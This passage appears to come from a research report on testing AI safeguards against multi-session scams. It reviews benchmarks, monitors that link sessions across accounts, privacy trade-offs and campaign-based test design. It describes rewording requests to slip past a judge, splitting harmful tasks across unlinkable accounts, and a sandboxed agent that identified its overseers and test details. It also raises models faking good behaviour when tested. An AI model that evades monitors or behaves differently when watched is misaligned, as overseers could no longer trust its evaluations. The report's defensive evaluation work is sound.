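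### FragBench

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) started from reports of 24 real cyber campaigns. In 13 of them, investigators had directly observed the attackers using AI. The researchers had a model split each campaign into 4 to 16 requests, created 100 variations, and reworded the requests to get them past a judge that reads one message at a time. They then checked in a sandbox that an agent could carry out the attack. Another model wrote matching innocent sessions on subjects such as system administration and course preparation.

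The single-message judge scores near chance because the researchers had reworded whatever it recognised. Its score therefore does not measure how often such judges miss attacks in practice, and is an unfair baseline for the detectors that model links between sessions.

These detectors treat each use of a tool as a point in a network and connect related points, for example when two sessions mention the same file or web address. Mehta's team tested four detectors designed for networks and three conventional ones, which scored 0.88 to 0.96 on F1, the combined measure of precision and recall used in the grooming studies.

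It is unclear how much of this success comes from linking sessions, because all seven detectors received a description of each event's links and none was tested without it. Three of the four types of link in that description connect events within a single session, so much of the detectors' accuracy may come from patterns that a session-level monitor could also use.

The detectors may also have learned to tell real logs from invented ones, because the attack logs came from sandbox runs while a model made up the innocent logs, including the tools' output. In an early version, the innocent sessions stood alone instead of forming chains, so they were almost trivial to separate from the attacks. The researchers then matched the chain lengths and file sizes, but left a full audit of the remaining differences for later. They also split the data by sample rather than by campaign, so a detector could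 train on one variation of an attack and be tested on another. Holding out whole campaigns would show whether a detector recognises new campaigns.

The pooled scores depend heavily on how common the attacks are. When the researchers mixed one campaign at a time with all the innocent test events, the best detector's F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.81. Its accuracy stayed at about 95%, but its F1 on the smallest campaign implies that only about 3% of its flags there were correct. The published scores also imply that harmful events outnumbered innocent ones in the pooled test, whereas they are rare on a real service.

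For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 and reports the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate below 10%. CSTM-Bench reports an F1 score but replaces precision with one minus the false positive rate, so readers can't compare the two benchmarks' scores.

### What a relationship version would need

FragBench's wider catalogue of incidents includes the fake dating agency that OpenAI reported, but the researchers did not make it one of their 24 campaigns. Two cyber sessions may share an exact file name, but if the dating agency were added, the detector would have to recognise that "José", "my older gentleman" and "him" may all refer to the same widower, in sessions written in different languages.

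The labels would also need to change, because CSTM-Bench can define an attack as a breach of the agent's policy, but writing affectionate messages may not breach any policy. A relationship version would need to record who is behind each persona, which target each message is for and what that target believes. It would also need gaps in the conversations, because a worker who uses the model only for translation has most of the conversation elsewhere. The innocent accounts should include people, such as translators and novelists, whose work also involves writing to several partners under several names.

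Timing also matters more, because a flag raised after the victim has paid is too late. CSTM-Bench's full-log and buffer readers give one verdict on a finished scenario, so their results don't show whether they could have warned anyone in time. Pramod and colleagues required the first flag to fall after an agent's first harmful commitment and before it completed its task. Their best monitors distinguished split-up attacks from innocent conversations well (AUC 0.95), but all of them were poor at raising the first flag within that interval.

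### When a service cannot link accounts

CSTM-Bench and FragBench both tell the detector which sessions or events to consider together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what a monitor can do without that knowledge. Suppose three accounts each ask a harmless question. In one case they belong to strangers, and in the other their owners combine the answers into something harmful. If the service receives identical traffic in both cases, a monitor of that traffic has to treat both the same way, so it either refuses the strangers or helps the attackers. A more capable model wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't with the identical transcripts from lawful and deceptive companion apps.

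Sun and colleagues also calculated what protection costs. In the simplest case, the attacker has one attempt and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from innocent ones. The monitor does best by concentrating on the part of the harmful task that the fewest other people ask for. If D innocent people ask for that part, and the monitor refuses B of them on average, the attacker's lowest possible chance of success is

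1 − B/D.

With 50 innocent requests, halving the attacker's chance of success means refusing 25 of them. No setting stops most attacks while refusing only a few innocent requests.

This trade-off improves if innocent users have long-standing accounts that the service recognises, because a new account is then evidence of an attack. Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears if attackers can keep trying. By contrast, a hypothetical monitor that could identify who was combining the answers could stop every attack in their model without refusing anyone else, so judging requests better can't replace knowing how they are linked.

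### Whether a relationship is easier to link

Someone who spreads a long deception across several accounts may be unable to make those accounts look unrelated. A technical task can be split into parts that have little in common, but each message in a relationship has to fit with the earlier ones. The widower expects Elena to remember his late wife, and anyone who takes over the chat has to keep Elena's story straight. If four accounts are used to help write to him, their requests will probably mention some of the same people and events, which requests from four strangers rarely would.

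*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support from tests of a monitor for cyberattacks spread over many accounts. The monitor groups similar sessions from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a model for review. With ten innocent conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, while an ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, it caught 66% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. The researchers report that the advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows very large, and a real service would have far more innocent traffic than their test did.

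Six people also spent two months trying to defeat this monitor. They reused material even after switching accounts, which made them easier to catch, but the monitor could fail to group related sessions that used different names for the same thing. Sun and colleagues adapted the design for a test in which innocent users asked for the same things as the attackers, and the adapted version blocked nothing at the permitted error rates. Grouping by similarity helps only if an attacker's accounts resemble one another more than they resemble other people's accounts.

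None of these studies measured how often scammers reuse names and life stories, or how much of that material reaches the model. A monitor would need many matching details to link accounts on a large service, because it would have so many pairs to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts had a 1% chance of matching on each detail, independent of the others, about 5,000 unrelated pairs would match on four details. Requiring six matches would reduce that to fewer than one pair on average, but a worker who pastes in one short message at a time may never supply six details.

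A correct match between accounts can also be misinterpreted. Two partners' accounts may match because each asked a chatbot about their relationship. A target who pastes in Elena's messages to ask whether she is real would match the scammer's account, and a poorly designed system could treat the victim as an accomplice. But if a human reviewer understood the match, it would be some of the best evidence available. Resold access, as in the dating-app case, causes the opposite problem because unrelated customers share one account.

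### What linking costs ordinary users

To notice that Elena's birthplace has changed after three weeks, a company has to keep the chats, or notes about them, for that long. It can't know in advance which accounts scammers will use, so if scammers are as rare as in the earlier examples, it will keep about 10,000 innocent histories for every scammer's. The most useful records for detecting romance scams are also among the most intimate, since they cover people's lovers, illnesses and grief. A data breach, a curious employee or a government demand could expose them. They also describe people such as the widower, who may never have used the service or agreed to its terms.

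The case for linking conversations is that some dangers are not visible in any single one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes this argument about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In rare high-risk situations, OpenAI has a model write short factual notes called safety summaries. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only when relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time.

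In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in harm-to-others cases and 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. The notes that the system writes about users scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. OpenAI does not report how often the system writes a note about someone who poses no risk.

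These notes do not cover fraud, though OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety. Extending them to romance scams would be difficult because, unlike a sign of suicidal intent, a birthplace or an affectionate message can't justify a note by itself. Notes narrow enough to protect privacy would leave out most of the evidence, and including it would mean keeping records of many users' romantic relationships.

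A company could store short numerical fingerprints of the text instead, which FragBench uses to find near-identical material. That would expose less if the data leaked, but anyone who obtained the fingerprints could compute fingerprints for a list of common names and look for matches. A fingerprint made to find similar wording also wouldn't connect "José" with "my older gentleman".

Linking accounts requires still more personal data. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment methods, device fingerprints, sign-in tokens and IP addresses, because these are harder to vary between accounts than user names. But families share cards and internet connections, and most scam workers who described their use of ChatGPT said they were told to hide their location with a VPN. Sun and colleagues list reputation, rate limits and payment among possible remedies, and acknowledge that stronger identity checks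 reduce access and privacy.

An identity check limits how many accounts each person can open, but a scam compound has many people. The division that Gressel's team mapped had about 300 staff, and many workers in such places are victims of trafficking. Captors could make these workers register under their real names, so any ban or police report would fall on the workers. Someone planning to leave a violent partner, or a gay person in a country that punishes homosexuality, might not ask for help if they had to show a passport first. Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues also mention, could let people prove that they have only one account without giving their name. This would reduce the harm to honest users but wouldn't stop a compound from registering 300 real people.

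Monitoring across sessions and accounts is easier to justify for operators than for private users. It is reasonable to require a business that runs thousands of romantic personas to identify itself and let the AI company keep its system prompts, and neither requirement involves storing users' confidences. These checks would need to cover resellers' customers, or a studio like the one behind the dating apps could avoid them by going through a reseller. For private accounts, a company could keep short-lived notes only after some other warning sign, though it would miss scams whose early messages give none. Comparing everyone's intimate conversations across accounts is much harder to defend, since neither CSTM-Bench nor FragBench provides evidence that it would find romance scams.

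## Designing a test of many-session deception

Each of the eight cases provides something needed for a test of many-session deception, but none involved tracking a scam through dozens of sessions and measuring whether any safeguard stopped it in time. The table's first column names the section that describes each case.

| Case | Unit judged | Target | Length | What counted as failure | Main weakness |
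|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week-long experiment with human participants | Relationship | 22 volunteers | 7 days | The volunteer trusted the AI or installed its app | Too few people to measure compliance |
| Filters that judge one message at a time | Message | Invented people in machine-written dialogues | 7 simulated days | No correct flag in the dialogue | No matched innocent courtships |
| A network of dating apps run on AI personas | Sampled exchange | At least 25,000 app users | 2 weeks of traffic | Claude stayed in persona | No failure rate or detection time |
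| Simulated scams with AI agents and AI targets | Run | Simulated people programmed to comply | One run across three services | An email asking for a bank transfer | Ten runs per model |
| Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests | Combined answer | None | Up to 12 requests per question | A correct answer to a harmful question | Technical questions, not relationships |
| Classifiers that read the whole conversation | Conversation, after each message | Adult decoys posing as children | About 2,000 messages | A missed or late warning | Innocent chats averaged 36 messages |
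| Memory that carries over between sessions | Reply | None | Stored context, then one request | A harmful or wrongly agreeable answer | Rarely used a product's own memory |
| Detection across separate sessions and accounts | Series of sessions | A workplace AI agent | 22 to 40 messages | A missed attack | 54 scenarios, with one verdict at the end |

### Choosing the claim

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a five-step process, in February 2025. The developer first writes down what its safeguards are required to do. For example, if its rules forbid users to commit fraud, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer also names the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.

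A developer could claim that its model will not assist a scam, that it will not perform one, or that its safeguards will catch a scam in time. Each claim needs its own campaigns, which are simulated scams that run from first contact to extraction. When testing whether the model assists scams, the simulated user is a scam worker. When testing whether it performs them, the operator is the deceiver and the user is an innocent target.

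Catching scams in time matters most, because a model has little reason to refuse a single friendly message. Suppose a developer claims that when a scam worker uses the chatbot every day for four weeks from one account, with memory on, the safeguards will stop the help or flag the account before the extraction stage. The safeguards then fail in any test campaign where the worker gets usable help and the extraction stage begins with no flag on the account.

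### Writing the campaigns

Each campaign has about 28 sessions, one a day, and a record that neither the model nor the safeguards receive. The record lists the persona's invented facts, the targets, what each target believes, and the session in which a manager takes over from the worker. A safeguard has to flag the campaign before that session. If the worker makes contact in sessions 1 to 3 and builds trust until session 24, a flag in session 25 is too late, even though the model never receives a request for money. The takeover session should vary between campaigns so that a developer can't tune a safeguard to flag just before it.

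CSTM-Bench shows why each attack needs an explicit deadline for detection. Azarafrooz set out to measure whether detectors flagged attacks before the last harmful step, but gives two different counts of attacks with that step marked, 19 of 26 and 6 of 26. Attacks without a marked last step count as caught in time if the detector flags them at all. For each of the three detectors, the published score for early detection is identical to the score for detection at any time, so the benchmark provides no information about detection speed.

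FragBench offers a way to keep a long campaign consistent. Mehta and colleagues listed what each request produces and what it needs from earlier ones, and a second researcher checked every campaign against the original incident report. In a romance scam, the same kind of list would record that session 19 relies on a sister invented in session 6. The researchers also found that rewording can make a request so innocent that the model no longer takes the intended action. A tester should therefore run each campaign on a model without safeguards first, because a campaign that gets no usable help from that model can't show that the safeguards work.

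Mai and colleagues fixed their prompts in advance to isolate the effect of wording. But a real worker who was refused would rephrase the request or open a new session, so the simulated worker should be free to do the same, up to a limit the tester sets beforehand. The choice of simulated workers can also skew the results. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study on how the selection of attack policies can make evaluations of monitors misleading. For example, if every simulated worker carelessly contradicted the persona's life story, the test would make a monitor that looks for contradictions seem more effective than it is.

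### Matching the innocent controls

Each deceptive campaign needs a matched benign control with the same number of sessions, similar message lengths, and as much affection and talk of money. If the campaign involves a worker who translates love letters, the control is a long-distance couple who share no language. A worker who keeps track of several biographies is matched with a novelist, and a persona that the model performs is matched with a lawful companion app. Each control has the same deadline as its campaign, so both have equally long to trigger a flag.

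The scams and the controls should come from the same process. Mehta's team generated its innocent sessions separately and then added errors, such as missing files, to about 30% of them to make them look like real runs. In a relationship test, both the scams and the controls would need missed days, typing mistakes and quarrels. The tester can then train a simple classifier on only session times, lengths and message counts. If the classifier can separate the scams from the controls, a safeguard could also separate them without detecting any deception.

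### Varying memory, context and accounts

The main run uses the conditions in the claim. Further runs change one condition at a time and reuse the same campaigns, so each campaign's results can be compared across conditions. One of these runs turns memory off. If its results differ from the main run's, the three-history test in "Memory that carries over between sessions" can show whether the difference comes from the length or the content of the history.

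When the model plays a persona, the tester varies the operator context between an openly labelled app and a falsely advertised one, as "A network of dating apps run on AI personas" suggests. Another set of runs spreads the same 28 sessions over four accounts, which the company can link in one version but not in the other.

### Scoring

The tester records whether the model refuses each request and rates the quality of any help it gives. Mai and colleagues used a six-level scale, on which 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, 3 is a draft that needs work and 4 is material ready for use. Levels 5 and 6 are for tools that carry out tasks. The scale works better for fraud plans than for romantic messages, because a warm reply to a widower reaches level 4 whether a scammer or his girlfriend asked for it. The tester therefore needs to know what help the same worker could get from the best open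 model.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* equates the risk from most responses with that of a basic internet search. But Mai's team acknowledges that it had no baseline from people using only a search engine, and relied on experts' intuition about what a search would find.

A model can grade thousands of sessions, but people have to check its grades. When Mai's team rated how usable the material was, GPT-4.1's agreement with experts was 0.72, compared with 0.85 between experts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

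The invented results below come from 300 campaigns and their 300 controls.

| Outcome | Scams | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused too often to be useful | 30 | 6 |
| A safeguard flagged the account before the deadline | 180 | 12 |
| A safeguard flagged the account after the deadline | 40 | 3 |
| No effective refusal and no flag | 50 | 279 |

The safeguards failed in 90 of the 300 scams, or 30% (95% confidence interval about 25% to 35%). They flagged 220 scams, but 40 of those flags came too late. The tester should also report the session in which each flag came, using the early-warning measures in "Classifiers that read the whole conversation".

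The safeguards also flagged 15 controls, or 5%. This rate applies to innocent people who closely resemble scammers, so it is probably higher than the rate for all users. To estimate the overall rate, the company could run the safeguards silently on real traffic and have reviewers check the flags. By the calculation in the section on classifiers, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000 for half of the flags to be right. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the company would need to test about 33,000 innocent accounts and get no false flags.

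### How many campaigns a test needs

The unit of analysis is the campaign, because one timely flag can stop a scam after many sessions in which the safeguards noticed nothing. If each campaign fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n campaigns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

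For n = 300, p is about 1%. At 28 sessions each, 300 campaigns take 8,400 sessions, and the controls take as many again.

Counting sessions instead of scams would make a developer's result look stronger without changing the bound per scam. A count of 8,400 clean sessions gives a bound of 0.036% per session, but a scam has 28 sessions, so the bound per scam is still about 1%.

A single failure in 300 campaigns raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to 1.6%. A test that allows for one failure needs 473 campaigns to keep the bound at 1%. The tester has to choose the number of campaigns in advance, since a developer who keeps adding campaigns until the bound looks acceptable will sometimes succeed by luck. Missed failures also raise the bound. If the grader recognises only 80% of real failures, finding none in 300 campaigns gives an upper bound of 1.25%.

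Two memory settings, two kinds of operator context and three account arrangements make 12 combinations to test. Spreading 300 campaigns across them leaves 25 for each, and if none of those 25 fail, the failure rate could still be as high as 11%. Running 300 campaigns for every combination would take 100,800 sessions. It makes more sense to run most of the campaigns under the conditions the claim covers.

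### When campaigns resemble one another

The 1% bound assumes that the campaigns are independent. In practice, a tester might write 30 plots and have a model produce ten versions of each. If a safeguard misses one version, it will probably miss others with the same plot. A common approximation for the number of independent campaigns that the set is worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

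where m is the number of versions per plot. The correlation ρ is 0 if versions of one plot are no more alike in their results than any other campaigns, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of campaigns | Highest failure rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The tester can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because without failures there is no variation to measure. The tester can instead estimate it by running the same campaigns against a weaker safeguard that sometimes fails, or assume the worst, that all variations of a plot succeed or fail together, and count only the plots. Under that assumption, a clean result on all 2,400 variations in FragBench (100 for each of 24 campaigns) would allow a failure rate of up to 12%, compared with 0.12% if the variations were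 independent.

The fraud evaluation by Mai's team has a similar problem. Its 94% credible interval for the share of refusals and generic answers runs only from 88.3% to 88.7%. An interval that narrow would fit about 100,000 independent responses, but all the responses came from 216 prompts in nine versions of three scenarios. The interval describes how the tested models answer those prompts, and the uncertainty about fraud in general is much larger. The AI Security Institute has released HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluations with this kind of nested structure, but testers would still need to write more plots.

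### From a result to a deployment decision

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harm. In a control case, the developer argues that safeguards prevent a capable model from being misused. The week-long experiment makes an inability case on trust-building hard to defend, so a developer would need a control case.

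Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. A red team, whose members earn money for getting past the safeguards, attempts a representative set of harmful requests. The developer measures how much time the safeguards cost them and uses the delay to estimate

expected harm per year = attempts × average chance of success × damage per success.

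It then subtracts the harm that would occur without the assistant. Safeguards lower the total because attackers need more time to reach the same chance of success, and some give up before then.

The hypothetical 30% failure rate would not support the developer's claim. A test with no failures would support it only alongside other arguments that Clymer and colleagues list. The test requests must represent real misuse, the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones, and the red team must be at least as capable as real attackers. The model must also behave the same way in the test as in deployment.

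This way of estimating harm fits romance scams poorly. The attackers in the example are novices who work alone with less than $30,000, whereas a scam compound has hundreds of staff. The calculation also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, but a scammer might also use the assistant to win more trust or reach more people. Finally, the developer has a month to repair failing safeguards. That is fast enough in the example because risk takes three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards collapse, but a 28-day scam would be over by then.

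Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately, by telling red-team members when they would have lost their accounts and adding the time needed to get new ones. If a scam worker needs half a day to replace an account, a ban delays a 28-day scam by less than 2%, so a safeguard could catch most accounts in time and still protect few targets. The test should therefore follow workers after a ban and record whether they continue the same relationships. A flag would be more useful if it also led to a warning to the messaging platform.

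AISI's remaining recommended steps are to list the planned safeguards, document the evidence for them, schedule regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is sufficient. AISI also recommends that outside parties gather or assess the evidence. The test would need to be run again for a new model or a redesigned memory feature, because the old result came from a different system.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said it expected to update these principles, but its red-team publications up to 23 November 2026 include no new edition. It did report in July 2026 that an international network of such institutes had completed its first best-practice guidance.

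### Contamination and models that recognise a test

A test becomes contaminated when its material reaches the developer's training data. If a developer trains a classifier on the campaigns it missed and then reruns them, the classifier may catch them only because it has memorised them. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer trains on the red team's requests only through the routine patching that also takes place after release. For slow deception, an outside evaluator could keep some plots secret and retire each one after use. Holding back only new versions of a known plot would give much weaker protection.

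A model may also work out that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on an AI agent it had placed in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running the sandbox and one of the human operators, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place. A campaign of 28 sessions gives a model many more chances to notice something artificial than a single prompt does.

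A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the results in either direction. The model might refuse more often because it expects to be graded, or help more readily because it believes nobody will be hurt. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. They were judging much weaker models, so a developer would need new evidence to make the same claim today.

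The tester can search the model's reasoning for mentions of a test, as Squire did in the free-furniture simulation, but the model may recognise signs of a test without mentioning them. The tester can check more directly by planting obvious clues to the test, such as an address at example.com, in half of the campaigns. If the failure rate changes, the model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises signs of a test, and the rate without the planted clues may be unreliable too.

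### Using human participants

In a test of whether safeguards catch scams in time, people who know the test's purpose can play the scam worker while software plays the targets, so no volunteers need to be deceived. Even a few dozen such people would help to check the simulated scam workers. If the people get past the safeguards more often than the simulated workers do, the simulation makes the safeguards look better than they are.

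A test needs people who might come to trust the model only if it measures how well the model builds trust. Gressel and colleagues sorted signs of distress in their volunteers into three levels of alert. At the middle level, staff would phone the volunteer the same day and offer them the chance to withdraw. The researchers also rehearsed handling a high-risk case before the study began.

Four weeks would give volunteers four times as long to grow attached, so the same protocol might not be enough. Researchers could tell volunteers at the start that some partners are AI and that some have hidden goals, without saying which. This would probably lower the trust scores and make the experiment less like a real scam, but volunteers would know what kind of deception they were agreeing to.

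### What to publish and what to withhold

Researchers differ in how much of their test material they release. Gressel's team published its synthetic dialogues and the code for its filter test, but not the AI partner's code and system prompts, the scam playbook or the interview transcripts. Mai's team shares its prompts, detailed scoring rules and code only with verified researchers who ask. Mehta's team published its campaigns, variations and innocent sessions, but only vetted researchers can get the attack requests that it reworded to get past a judge. It also published the rewording software without the sensitive prompts, so a skilled attacker could probably rebuild some of the restricted material.

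For a many-session test, the developer can safely publish the claim, the definition of failure, the number of plots, the types of control and the full results, including when each flag came. It should withhold the persona instructions, the wording that got past the safeguards, and the exact signals and thresholds that trigger a flag. Keeping the plots secret also prevents contamination, but then the public can't judge whether the scams were realistic or the controls well matched, so at least one independent evaluator should have access to everything.
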